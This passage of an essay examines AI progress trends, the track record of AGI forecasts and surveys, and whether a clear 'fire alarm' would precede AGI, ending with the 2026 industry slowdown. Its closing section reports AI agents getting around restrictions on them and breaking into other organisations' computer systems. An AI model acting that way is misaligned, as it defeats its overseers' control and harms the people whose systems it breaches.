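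With these settings, a rise from 5% to 97.6% would take 16 months. Scores on FrontierMath Tier 4 rose that much in about 14 months, which can be explained without a sudden gain in ability. This is a weak test, though, because the width was an assumption and some logistic curve will fit any two rising scores.

Opus 5's score on ARC-AGI-3 can be used to check a curve drawn through the scores of Opus 4.6, which has an ECI of 155, and Astra, which has an ECI of 167. The curve has a width of about 2 points and predicts that Opus 5, with an ECI of 161.6, would score 11%, but ARC Prize measured 30%. Opus 5 may have improved at unfamiliar games by more than its general ability would suggest, or its ability may be higher than 161.6. At 164.7, the top of its 90% interval, the curve predicts 35%.

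Epoch AI has fitted S-shaped curves to real benchmarks, and their steepness varies a good deal. Scores approach the maximum quickly on some tests and rise over years on others. The steep curves attract more attention. Designers also aim for tests that current models fail, because a test that every model passes can't distinguish between them. New benchmarks therefore tend to start at the flat bottom of the curve.

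The smoothness of the combined index is weaker evidence of gradual progress than it looks. Averaging over 41 tests hides a jump in any one of them, and an ability that none of the tests measures could jump without affecting the index. The index also doesn't define a score that would count as AGI.

### Reasoning models as a candidate breakthrough

Reasoning models are the best candidate for a sudden breakthrough since GPT-4, if there was one. Developers use reinforcement learning to train these models to work through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI released the first two, o1-preview and o1-mini, in September 2024, and Epoch AI notes that the speed-up in its index roughly coincides with the rise of reasoning models.

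The ECI record rose by 3.8 points from GPT-4 in March 2023 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024, or 3.0 a year. (An earlier edition gives 4.2.) Over the next six months, to December 2024, o1 raised the record by another 12.7 points, which would have taken about four years at the earlier rate.

This is far short of the ten years that AI Impacts requires for a discontinuity. At 3.0 points a year, o1 would have needed an ECI of about 161.5 to be ten years ahead of the trend. The first model to score that high was GPT-5.5 Pro, in April 2026.

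The gain also came in more than one step. In September o1-mini beat the record by 6.6 points, and in December o1 beat o1-mini by 6.0. Each was about two years ahead of the old trend. A discontinuity is a single advance. If successive releases were added together, any period of faster growth would eventually count as a jump. Anyone who saw o1-mini's result also had three months' warning that the old trend had broken.

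Reasoning can't account for all of the 12.7 points either. Over the same six months, the best score by a model without reasoning rose from 130.0 to 135.2, so o1 led other current models by 7.5 points.

Even four years is probably too many, because the calculation starts just after GPT-4, which was itself a large advance. Claude 3 Opus, the best model a year later, scored only 0.3 points higher, so the old trend looks slow when measured from GPT-4. Epoch's longer-run figure for progress before April 2024 is 8 points a year. At that rate, the gain by December equals about 1.6 years of progress, which puts o1 only about one year ahead of the trend.

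Other companies caught up quickly. In January 2025 DeepSeek, a Chinese company, released a reasoning model that scored 139.7, between o1-mini and o1. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached 141.8 in February. This is roughly what Christiano expects in a crowded field, where rivals soon adopt a good idea. It also lends some support to Alexander's view that a new method can build on what companies already have.

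The lasting change was in the rate of progress. Epoch AI finds that the record has risen by 14 points a year since reasoning models appeared, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. An advance can therefore more than double the rate of later progress and still be missed by someone watching only for a discontinuity, such as a jump equal to ten years of progress.

### Whether progress has sped up again

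METR looked for a further speed-up inside Anthropic, where it worked from August to October 2026 with access to unreleased models. Scores on Anthropic's own version of the ECI have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, according to METR's main estimate, quoted in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* The 95% interval is 1.5 to 2.8. METR estimated that about 80% of the speed-up came from using AI in the research, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), but called this very uncertain. It gave little weight to informal polls in which staff said AI made them up to 12 times as fast.

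If the figure is right, it is the best evidence so far that AI has begun to speed up its own development. But outsiders can't check it properly. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR also warned that the index covers easily checked tasks, and that progress may have been unusually slow in the comparison period.

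Whether progress appears to be speeding up also depends on which models are counted. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that Anthropic's public models alone could be read as showing one step up at Mythos and no other change of pace, but he thinks the unreleased models rule that reading out. Naam replies that much of Anthropic's public gain came from catching up with its rivals. He also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs explains much of the speed-up.

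The industry's public record doesn't show a doubling of the rate. It rose by 17 points from GPT-5 in August 2025 to Astra in September 2026, or about 16 a year, close to the rate since 2024. Companies may have better unreleased models, in which case the public record would show the change late. If the true rate reached 30 points a year, the invented benchmark with a width of 3 points would go from 5% to 95% in seven months.

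## How forecasts of AI have turned out

In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, wrote that machines would be able to do any work a man can do within twenty years, but in 1985 they could do very little of it. In July 2025 an AI model reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad. A group of unusually accurate forecasters had given this a 2.3% chance of happening by then. Famous errors can therefore be found to support the suspicion that forecasters expect too much of AI, or that they expect too little. Larger collections of forecasts are a better guide, though none is very good.

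### The early optimists

Other early researchers were as hopeful as Simon. The organisers of the Dartmouth conference wrote in 1955 that ten carefully chosen people could make a significant advance in one summer. But many people interested in AI were more cautious than its leaders. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019) recounts that when Donald Michie polled people attending a lecture series at University College London in 1972, most of them thought that something like human-level AI would take fifty years or more. It had not arrived by 2022, so they were right to expect at least that long a wait.

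*How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) is the best-known study of early forecasts. Its data come from two researchers at the Singularity Institute, which Yudkowsky had co-founded, who searched the literature and collected 257 predictions about AI made since 1950. Of these, 95 gave a date for AI with roughly human abilities. Armstrong reduced each date to a single year, using the midpoint if the forecaster gave a range.

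The experts' predictions often differed by fifty years. About a third of them (21 of 62) put human-level AI between 16 and 25 years away, as did a slightly larger share of predictions by journalists and other non-experts (13 of 33). The fifteen predictions that had already failed had given similar waiting times. Armstrong and Sotala tested a popular theory that AI researchers predict AGI will arrive just in time to save them from dying of old age. They rejected it because only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death.

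The study can't show that experts always expect AGI too early. Nobody had built human-level AI by 2012, so the only predictions of its arrival that could be judged by then were those whose dates had passed, and all of these had failed. The failures therefore came disproportionately from people who expected it soon. A forecast made in 1990 that AI would take forty years, for example, couldn't be counted as too early until after 2030.

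Saying "about twenty years" decade after decade isn't necessarily a mistake either, because it would be right every time if AGI had a constant hazard rate, like the 20-sided die. The close resemblance between the experts' answers and the journalists' is stronger evidence against the experts, because people who knew something about the date should have answered differently from people who didn't.

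Armstrong and Sotala think forecasting AGI is a task poorly suited to experts. People become good at forecasting when they soon learn whether they were right, and nobody has had that feedback about a date for AGI. Many forecasters also assumed that AI would arrive once computers matched some property of the brain, such as its number of operations per second. This treats AGI as a matter of hard work and money, which people can schedule fairly well. The schedule is of little use if AGI also needs a new insight, and forecasters often gave no reason to rule that out.

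Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh examined five well-known cases in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous artificial intelligence predictions* and found that experts were generally overconfident. The cases included both enthusiasts and two philosophers who had criticised AI, Hubert Dreyfus and John Searle.

### The 2022 tournament

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute recruited 169 people for a tournament about threats to humanity. The group consisted of experts on particular risks and superforecasters, who are people with a proven record of accuracy in forecasting tournaments. According to the institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the tournament ran from June to October, so it ended shortly before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

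The participants answered 172 questions, and the outcomes of 38 are now known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that participants had assigned to the actual results on four tests of AI.

| What happened | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| The score reached on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
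| The score reached on MMLU, exam questions | 7.2% | 25% |
| The score reached on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Four unlikely results out of four are stronger evidence against a forecaster than one would be. If the results had been independent, the superforecasters' figures would imply about a 1 in 32,000 chance of all four happening. But they weren't independent, because all four depended on how quickly language models improved. If they had been so closely linked that the Olympiad medal guaranteed the other three, the chance would have been 2.3%, or about 1 in 43. The superforecasters did badly on either calculation. The experts also did poorly, but their figures give a chance between 1 in 500 and 1 in 12, so bad luck could explain it.

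The same people were too optimistic about green technology, so they didn't underestimate technology in general. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, when the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that take carbon dioxide from the air captured about 10,000 tonnes that year, when the median superforecaster had expected 320,000 and the median expert 600,000.

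The forecasters were right about many other questions, especially ones about unlikely events that did not happen. But this took little skill, since individual forecasters were no more accurate than a rule that assumed nothing would change, or one that extended the current trend. Over all the questions, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than a single person's, but not clearly more accurate than extending the trend.

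Superforecasters gave a 1% chance that Nick Bostrom will say by 2030 that AGI exists, and experts gave a 9% chance.

### Surveys and their wording

Surveys of AI researchers are larger than the tournament, but the answers depend heavily on the question. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), by Katja Grace and colleagues, reports a survey of researchers who had published at two leading conferences in 2015. The survey used two milestones that AI Impacts still uses. "High-level machine intelligence" is AI that can, without help, do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. "Full automation of labour" is reached when people could build machines to do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers.

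The researchers' median estimate was about 45 years for high-level machine intelligence (Yudkowsky's essay gives 44) and 121 years for full automation. An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that could do every task could also do every occupation. Full automation should therefore come no later than high-level machine intelligence, but the researchers put it 76 years later. Yudkowsky treated this as a sign that their answers weren't based on a model.

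The usual reply is that the two groups had been thinking about different things. People asked about all occupations had first answered questions about particular ones, such as truck driver and surgeon, and named a job they thought would be among the last to be automated. Someone who has just thought about a job that is hard to automate will probably give a later date than someone who goes straight to a question about "every task".

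If this is what happened, carelessness isn't the whole explanation, and the longer estimate may even be the more considered one. But the two medians still can't both be good forecasts. Other changes in wording also affect the answers. Asking participants for a probability by a year the survey chooses tends to produce later dates than asking them to name the year by which they see a 50% chance.

Grace says in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that she has led the survey four times. The latest edition came out in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) gives the median forecasts for high-level machine intelligence from all four.

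| Year of survey | High-level machine intelligence | Years away | Full automation of labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 45 | 2137 |
| 2022 | 2059 | 37 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 24 | 2116 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 18 | 2098 |

The gap between the two milestones was still 56 years in the latest edition. According to Portfolio, Grace and her colleagues say it isn't clear why the gap is so large, although the definitions and how the questions were asked probably contribute.

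The researchers surveyed for the new edition answered in December 2024, well before GPT-5 or GPT-6 Astra came out. Grace and her colleagues sent invitations to 19,874 addresses. About 10% replied, and 1,580 answers remained after the team removed people it had invited by mistake. The sample probably includes too few people from the leading AI companies, because those companies now publish less at the conferences where the team finds people to invite.

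Older surveys suggest that experts have not moved their dates earlier as steadily as this series alone implies. In *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Müller and Bostrom polled four groups of experts in 2012 and 2013, and the median answer was an even chance of high-level machine intelligence around 2040 to 2050. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports a 2019 survey with a median of 2060. A small panel in that survey had also answered Grace's questions in 2016, and their date moved later, from 2062 to 2076, though the change was not statistically significant.

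These surveys asked different people slightly different questions, but experts in 2024 gave much the same date as experts in 2012, even though more than a third of the time until that date had passed. This doesn't fit the old joke that AGI is always twenty years away. If it were, the date would have moved from the 2030s to the 2040s.

### AI 2027 and other recent forecasts

Daniel Kokotajlo and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project published the AI 2027 scenario in April 2025. It describes an intelligence explosion in 2027, in which AI systems take over AI research and improve ever faster. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Kokotajlo's median estimate for the explosion had moved to 2028 before publication. The team kept 2027 in the story because changing it would have been annoying and 2027 was still his single most likely year.

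AI Futures graded the scenario's predictions for 2025 and found that progress had been slower than predicted. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), a December update, put full automation of coding about three to five years later than the group's earlier model had. An important reason was that the group now expected AI to help less with AI research before that point. 一色 (2026), in *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？*, gives the new central dates as May 2031 for an AI that could take over coding and July 2034 for superintelligence.

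Several newspapers exaggerated how much the group's forecast had changed. Longterm Wiki's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* summarises the group's complaint that the newspapers had compared its old most likely year with its new median. The median is usually later than the most likely year when a forecaster sees some chance of a very long wait.

During 2026 the group's forecasts moved back toward earlier dates. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) is subtitled "We told you we'd be updating in both directions!", and *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports slightly shorter timelines. The reference list of *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) includes a November update titled "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All". AI Futures may be right to change its mind so often, but a reader who adopted its central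 date at any point would soon have had to change it by several years.

Naam disagrees with the latest move. He finds that from June to October 2026, the real research tasks that AI could complete at OpenAI with 80% success lengthened much more slowly than AI 2027 implied.

Forecasts on Metaculus, a website that combines its users' predictions, have also moved in both directions. Between 2021 and 2023, the forecast date for the first general AI system moved from 2049 to 2033. But in 2025 and 2026, the date for "weakly general AI" moved later, while scores on many tests were rising quickly. This may be partly due to the question's wording, which requires a single system to pass several specific tests, including one modelled on the Loebner Prize, a chatbot contest that no longer runs. A forecaster might think a system could pass them all and still expect a delay before anybody arranges the tests.

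The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of experts and superforecasters. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that in April and May the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median date is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065. Including the possibility that it doesn't happen, the chance is roughly 20% by 2039 and 40% by 2050. Superforecasters gave a median of 2047. The institute set a high bar for AGI: a system that outperforms a professional in the top tenth of every mainly non-physical occupation, on nearly all the useful tasks, for at most five times the cost.

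The Forecasting Research Institute asks experts to predict what their panel will say because there is no agreed test for AGI. The results can easily mislead readers. In one, the average expert thought that 23% of panellists would say in 2030 that AI most closely matched a scenario of rapid progress. An expert could be sure that the scenario won't happen and still expect 23% of her colleagues to say that it has. The institute changed the wording of this result after criticism of an earlier report, according to the discussion under its *Introducing LEAP*.

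The panel's near-term forecasts already look low. In April, by METR's measure, the longest tasks on which a model succeeded 80% of the time took people 1.5 hours. The median expert expected this to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published a figure of 3.1 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, so more than four-fifths of the growth expected by the end of the year had already happened.

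A group with much shorter timelines did better on a similar exercise. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes these forecasters as mostly junior AI professionals, half of whom expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030. According to AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, their median forecasts for 2025 were about right on benchmarks and too low on AI companies' revenue. The group also overestimated how much the public would care about AI.

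The boldest public predictions about AI have mostly been too early. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks eleven prominent predictions, and five had been settled by September 2026. Of those five, only the prediction of an Olympiad gold medal came true on time. The misses included Elon Musk's prediction of an AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025 and a claim that AI would make radiologists obsolete by 2021. The website selects attention-grabbing predictions, so it is bound to include many from people who expected a great deal of AI.

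People's jobs also affect what they expect. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) found that 91% of Anthropic's staff expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of American adults. The staff know more about the company's unreleased models, but they have chosen to work there and may gain financially if AI succeeds.

Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports an October 2026 poll in which Cybernews asked 103 researchers about AGI. Of these, 52.4% thought it needed a fundamental breakthrough, but 66% thought it already existed or would arrive within five years. These shares add up to more than 100%, so at least 18% of the researchers held both opinions. The sample is too small to represent the field, but it shows that some researchers who think AGI needs a breakthrough don't conclude that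 it must be far off.

### Do forecasts come out too late?

Repeatedly revising a forecast in the same direction can be a sign of bias, because a forecaster who expects new evidence to move her estimate a certain way on average should have moved it already.

Forecast dates also tend to move later as years pass without AGI. If AGI had a constant 2% chance of arriving each year, the median wait would always be 34 years, so a forecaster would have said 2050 in 2016 and 2058 in 2024. In Grace's surveys the median moved 19 years earlier over the same period, so the researchers must have seen evidence that outweighed the years without AGI.

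Even so, this is only moderate evidence of bias. The four surveys contain three changes, all towards earlier dates, and three coin tosses all land the same way a quarter of the time. The largest change, twelve years, came between 2022 and 2023, as did much of Metaculus's fall. Both probably reflect ChatGPT and GPT-4, in which case they would not be independent evidence of bias. One great surprise can also justify a large revision by people who had made no mistake beforehand.

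It would be a mistake to correct for the bias by extending the trend. In Grace's surveys, the expected wait shrank from 45 years to 18 in eight years, and at that pace it would reach zero around 2030. But when AI Futures pushed its dates back in 2025, the same method would have implied that AGI was getting further away, just before the group moved its dates earlier again.

The tournament is better evidence of bias because its forecasts could be checked against what happened. But the sample is small, and because all four results depended on language models, they are closer to one observation than four. They also come from the easily checked tasks on which AI improves fastest. Someone could have underestimated all four and still be right that AI will take a long time to do a whole job reliably.

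The institute also found that forecasters who did well on questions settled by 2025 were no more likely to expect a catastrophe by 2100, or to dismiss one, than those who did badly. This comparison concerned risks, not dates for AGI, but it's a reason to doubt that someone who predicts a few test scores well can also predict AGI reliably.

The record gives people who expect slow progress on benchmarks good reason to move their forecasts earlier. It supports a smaller change to AGI dates, since nobody knows how closely benchmark progress tracks progress toward AGI. It most strongly supports wider ranges, because experts have disagreed by decades, contradicted themselves when the wording of a question changed, and revised their dates by many years at a time.

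Scott Alexander's forecast in Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* spans a wide range of dates. He gives AGI a 25% chance of arriving by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045, defining it as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs.

A forecast with a wider spread can give AGI a higher chance of arriving in the next few years, even if the median date is the same. Suppose two people both have a median date of 2050, which is 24 years away. One gives a 50% chance that AGI will take between 20 and 29 years, and the other gives a 50% chance that it will take between 12 and 48. If each person's probabilities follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the first gives AGI practically no chance of arriving within five years, while the second gives it about 6%. The second person also gives a 25% chance that AGI will take more than 48 years, so she isn't more optimistic about AI.

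## Whether a clear warning would come first

Someone who distrusts forecasts of AGI may prefer to wait for clear signs before acting. This works only if a sign appears early enough to act on and enough people recognise it. In his 2017 essay, Yudkowsky compares such a sign to a fire alarm and argues that none will come. He bases much of his case on an experiment about how people behave when a room fills with smoke.

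### The smoke experiment

In *Group Inhibition of Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*, Latané and Darley (1968) had students fill in questionnaires in a room, then let artificial smoke in through a vent. Some students were alone, some sat with two actors told to stay calm, and some sat with two other students who knew as little as they did.

Of the students who were alone, 75% reported the smoke, compared with 10% of those who sat with the actors. Somebody reported it in only three of the eight groups made up of three real students. If each student in a group had been as likely to report the smoke as a student alone, at least one person would have reported it in 98% of groups (1 − 0.25³). Only one of the 24 students in these groups reported it in the first four minutes, and some groups stayed in their seats until they were coughing.

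Students who stayed said afterwards that they hadn't thought there was a fire. Latané and Darley argue that people look at others to judge whether they are in danger. Each student saw calm faces and felt reassured, without realising that the others were looking at her for the same reason. Yudkowsky puts more weight on embarrassment, because people don't want to be the one who panics over nothing.

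Eight groups are too few for precise percentages, but many later experiments have found that people are less likely to act when others are present. *Bystander Effect* (Barleben and O'Mahony) describes a 1981 review in which people helped more often alone than in groups in 48 of 56 comparisons. About 75% of those alone helped, against less than 53% of those in groups. *The Bystander-Effect* (Fischer, Krueger and colleagues, 2011) combined 105 results from more than 7,700 participants and found a modest average effect of about a third of a standard deviation.

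The bystander effect was weaker when the danger was obvious. In an experiment reported by the British Psychological Society, participants saw a man become violent towards a woman. When he was small and thin, 50% of participants who were alone went to help her, but only 6% of those with company did. When he was large and brutal, the figures were 44% and 40%.

Lumen Learning's *Group Behavior* describes a study of 219 street disputes recorded by security cameras in three countries. Bystanders stepped in almost every time, and more often when more of them were present. This can be true even if each person is less likely to help when others are around. If a person alone has a 50% chance of helping, and each of three people together has a 30% chance, at least one of the three will help 66% of the time. A street fight is also much easier to recognise as an emergency than smoke that might be steam.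 So the smoke experiment is a good model for AI only if the danger from AI stays ambiguous, and Yudkowsky thinks it will.

### Why Yudkowsky expects no alarm

Yudkowsky points out that a fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke coming from under a door, because most alarms are false. Yet people who would feel foolish reacting to the smoke will walk out when they hear the alarm. He concludes that the alarm works mainly by creating common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows something, knows that everyone else knows it, and so on. This lets people leave without worrying about looking frightened.

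On this view, people concerned about AGI are waiting for permission to act. Yudkowsky suggests a way to check this. Someone who thinks AGI has an even chance of arriving within a certain number of years, but feels too unsure to act, can imagine that everyone else gives the same probability and agrees on what to do about it. If acting then feels much easier, uncertainty about AGI wasn't what held them back, because the probability is the same in both cases.

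The test is useful but not quite fair, because everybody's agreement that a precaution was right would be some evidence that it was. A person who felt more willing to act could be responding to that evidence as well as to a more embarrassing motive.

Yudkowsky doesn't think any achievement in AI could serve as a clear warning, because people can always decide, often correctly, that the task was easier than it looked. When IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, researchers learned more about chess than about intelligence, since the program's methods were hard to apply to anything else. He expects this to keep happening, because the first impressive tasks that machines master will tend to be the ones whose difficulty people had most overestimated. He took AlphaGo's success at Go more seriously because he thought its methods were more general. But he didn't know whether it meant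 AGI was ten years away, and he was sure that others could reasonably say Go had also been easier than it looked.

We can use Bayes' rule to see why a milestone may fail to bring people together even when nobody is being stubborn. Suppose two people each give AGI a 10% chance of arriving within five years, and then an AI passes some difficult test. Both think this would happen in 80% of the worlds where AGI is near. The first thinks it would happen in only 10% of the worlds where AGI is far off, so her estimate rises to 47%. The second suspects that the test has a shortcut and thinks an AI would pass it in 70% of those worlds. His estimate rises to 11%. They agreed before the test, and now they are 36 points apart. (All these figures are invented.)

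Yudkowsky also predicted that any general panic about AI before AGI arrived would be "based on terrible reasoning", unrelated to how close AGI really was, and focused on fairly trivial dangers. He expected institutions that had ignored the problem to keep handling it badly, since a warning wouldn't give anyone skills they lacked.

### Grace's reply

Grace (2021) agreed with about half of Yudkowsky's essay. She accepted that fear of embarrassment probably makes people too slow to respond to danger. But she doubted that fire alarms work as he described, or that people need anything like one to act.

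People often ignore real alarms. Grace describes a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment, which the researchers never wrote up, in which an alarm also rang. The person alone got up to investigate, but the people sitting with actors stayed seated. In another filmed test, people who heard an alarm mostly waited for somebody to tell them what to do. She also mentions a 1979 fire at a Woolworths in Manchester that killed ten people, all in the restaurant, where some customers had reportedly wanted to finish their meals or pay before leaving. She isn't sure how well the evidence supports this explanation for the deaths.

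Research on evacuation gives her some support. *Pedestrian behavior during evacuation from road tunnel in smoke condition* describes a test in which bus passengers stayed seated through smoke and a siren until a recorded voice told them to get out. *Risk perception in fire evacuation behavior revisited*, a review, cites cinema experiments in which people who stayed seated could keep others from leaving.

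Grace thinks fire alarms help by waking people who are asleep and alerting those who can't see the fire. The noise makes staying unpleasant. In a school or a student residence, somebody in charge requires everyone to leave, so leaving doesn't show fear. An alarm also gives a nervous person something to point to besides her own judgement. These effects can happen gradually, and to some people but not others. Someone worried about AI can already point to a survey or a surprising new model, and each piece of evidence makes it slightly easier to speak up.

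She believes groups usually respond to danger through a gradual exchange. One person asks whether anyone else smells something, another says yes, perhaps smoke, and someone goes to look. If the worry still seems justified after each step, people become more willing to express it. The first person to leave takes the largest social risk and makes leaving easier for the next.

Her historical examples fit this pattern fairly well. A few scientists worried about the ozone layer before the US National Academy of Sciences supported their theory in a 1976 report, and several countries then banned the chemicals responsible. A few biologists raised concerns about combining DNA from different organisms, and the growing argument led to the Asilomar conference on safety, although some scientists objected until the end. Neither case needed a single event that convinced everyone. The nearest thing to an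 alarm on her list is the bombing of Hiroshima, but Japan still had not surrendered when the United States bombed Nagasaki three days later.

A commenter on Grace's essay objected that natural alarms might be rare and that this might be the whole problem. Covid spread around the world, the Challenger space shuttle exploded, and the planet is still warming, though some people warned early in each case. The objection is strong because Grace's examples show that concern can grow without an alarm, but not that it usually grows fast enough. She concedes part of this, writing that the usual process "doesn't look obviously up to the challenge" of AI. Her list is also short, and she describes it as the cases she happened to know something about.

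Grace also raised the possibility that the group is sometimes right and the lone individual too nervous. Shirado, Crawford and Christakis (2020) tested something close to this in *Collective communication and behaviour in response to uncertain 'Danger' in network experiments*. They put 2,480 people into 108 online groups and gave each person $2. Anyone could pay $1 to evacuate. Those who stayed lost everything if a disaster struck, as it did in half the games. One player in every group knew beforehand whether it would strike, and players could send their neighbours a signal meaning "safe" or "danger".

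When a disaster was coming, people in groups evacuated no more often than isolated people did, and in most kinds of group they evacuated less. Reassuring signals spread faster than warnings, whether or not they were true. But when no disaster was coming, communication prevented many needless evacuations. In groups of 20, between 55% and 63% of people made the right choice, compared with 52% of isolated people. Groups were therefore more accurate overall but worse when a disaster was coming, which is when mistakes mattered most. That weakness is worrying if AGI is dangerous.

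### Signs chosen in advance

Grace notes that people build fire alarms, agree on what they mean and decide who has to leave. She suggests doing the same for AI by choosing measurable signs before anyone has a stake in the result and getting respected institutions to commit to a response.

The computer scientist Oren Etzioni, who then ran the Allen Institute for AI, proposed some warning signs in early 2020 in an article called "How to know if artificial intelligence is about to destroy civilization". He compared them to the canaries that miners once took underground, which collapsed before the gas was strong enough to kill a person. *New article from Oren Etzioni*, a reader's summary, lists four: AI that can formulate its own learning problems, fully self-driving cars, AI doctors, and success at limited versions of the Turing test, such as Winograd schemas. Etzioni thought success at the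 full Turing test, in which a machine must pass for human in conversation, would come too late to be a warning. If one of his signs appeared, he wrote, there would be "ample time" to design off-switches and agree on what AI must not do.

One of the four had arguably been beaten already. A history of the Winograd schemas by Vid Kocijan and colleagues, whose title calls the result a "defeat" of the test, records that several language models had scored above 90% by 2019. Gary Marcus, who helped write the paper, did not take this as a sign that AGI was near. That is much what Yudkowsky would have predicted, and Marcus had a reasonable case, since the models of 2019 were poor at most other things.

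It's harder to say whether the others have come true:

- Taxis without drivers have carried the public in parts of some American cities since 2020, but a strict reader could say that a fully self-driving car must work wherever a person can drive.
- AI models do well on many written medical cases, while human doctors remain responsible for nearly all treatment.
- AI agents do a good deal of the engineering in AI research, but METR's trial of tests designed by AI suggests that people are still better at deciding what is worth learning.

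The summarizer also argued that companies would have to solve limited safety problems before they could sell self-driving cars or AI doctors. If so, companies would gain some useful experience from building these canaries, though it might not carry over to AGI.

The plan depends most on having what Etzioni calls "ample time", and a list of signs can't be evidence that we would have it. A sign gives useful warning only if it reliably comes well before AGI, and nobody has seen AGI arrive. Even for single skills that researchers had already named, forecasts made by fine-tuning smaller models gave about a year's warning at best.

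Cremer and Whittlestone (2021), in *Artificial Canaries*, tried to choose signs more systematically. They proposed asking experts which advances AI still needs and which of these depend on others, then drawing the answers as a diagram with arrows. An advance with many arrows leading out of it would make a good canary, because many other advances would depend on it. The book version of *Artificial Canaries* calls the method a prototype and applies it to two cases, the arrival of high-level machine intelligence and uses of AI that could undermine democracy. The method can help experts discover where they disagree, but it will miss any advance that none of them has thought of, and the diagram will be only as good as their guesses about which advances depend on others.

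ARC-AGI-3 came closer than any of Etzioni's signs to being an alarm set in advance. It had a numerical score and the backing of a respected organisation, and François Chollet had said beforehand what a rapid rise would mean. The score rose rapidly within six months, and people still disagreed about what had happened. There was also no agreed response, so nobody was obliged to act.

### The reaction in 2026

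During 2026, AI agents at leading companies repeatedly got around the restrictions on them and in some cases broke into other organisations' computer systems. Employees of AI companies published an open letter in July, and the companies then began to slow parts of their work. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes a two-week August pause in some reinforcement learning for its latest models and a longer hold on its largest planned training run. At the end of that month, Anthropic announced that it had suspended its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks.

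On 12 September Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, published an essay called "We Must Pace the Frontier". He wrote that AI systems across the industry were starting to help build their successors. He proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress between companies, and cooperating between countries. Anthropic committed to accepting outside evaluators without waiting for anyone else. ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026) reports that Musk, who runs the rival company xAI, wrote "Dario is right", and that Altman agreed and promised that OpenAI would accept outside evaluators too.

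Not everybody joined them. Mark Zuckerberg implied that the industry didn't need a general slowdown, although Meta had delayed one of its own models, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). President Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president.

Later that month, OpenAI also paused training and testing of its most capable models, and any use of them with outside tools, according to *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (Press Trust of India, 2026). OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident it had better safeguards. It also shelved a model it had planned to release in October.

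On 29 September Trump and six companies, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, signed what the White House called an accord on superintelligence. The companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee safety. The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, though Trump called it "morally binding". The Associated Press, in *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution* (2026), reports that he also promised that day never to hold AI back. Three days earlier he had said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes".

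### How the two predictions did

Most of this is compatible with Grace's view. Concern rose sharply, and in steps, without any agreement that AGI had arrived. She also thought a public statement by a respected person, such as the physicist Stephen Hawking, was more like a fire alarm than AlphaGo was, because somebody takes responsibility for the judgement and others can then follow. Amodei's essay resembles such a statement. Two of his competitors agreed with him within days, and one made a similar commitment.

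Altman and Musk also had other reasons to agree. A company that slows down alone may lose customers, so each would prefer its rivals to slow down too, and agreeing in public is easy. The pauses are better evidence of real concern because they delayed products. But they mostly followed failures inside the companies that paused, so they don't show that the managers had become convinced that AGI was near.

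Yudkowsky was right that no sign would bring people to agree. Nvidia and Meta signed the same accord, though Nvidia's chief executive says that AGI is already here and Meta's saw no need for a general slowdown. In November Yann LeCun was still arguing against people who expected AI to surpass human intelligence within a year or so. Researchers also disagreed that autumn about whether progress had sped up.

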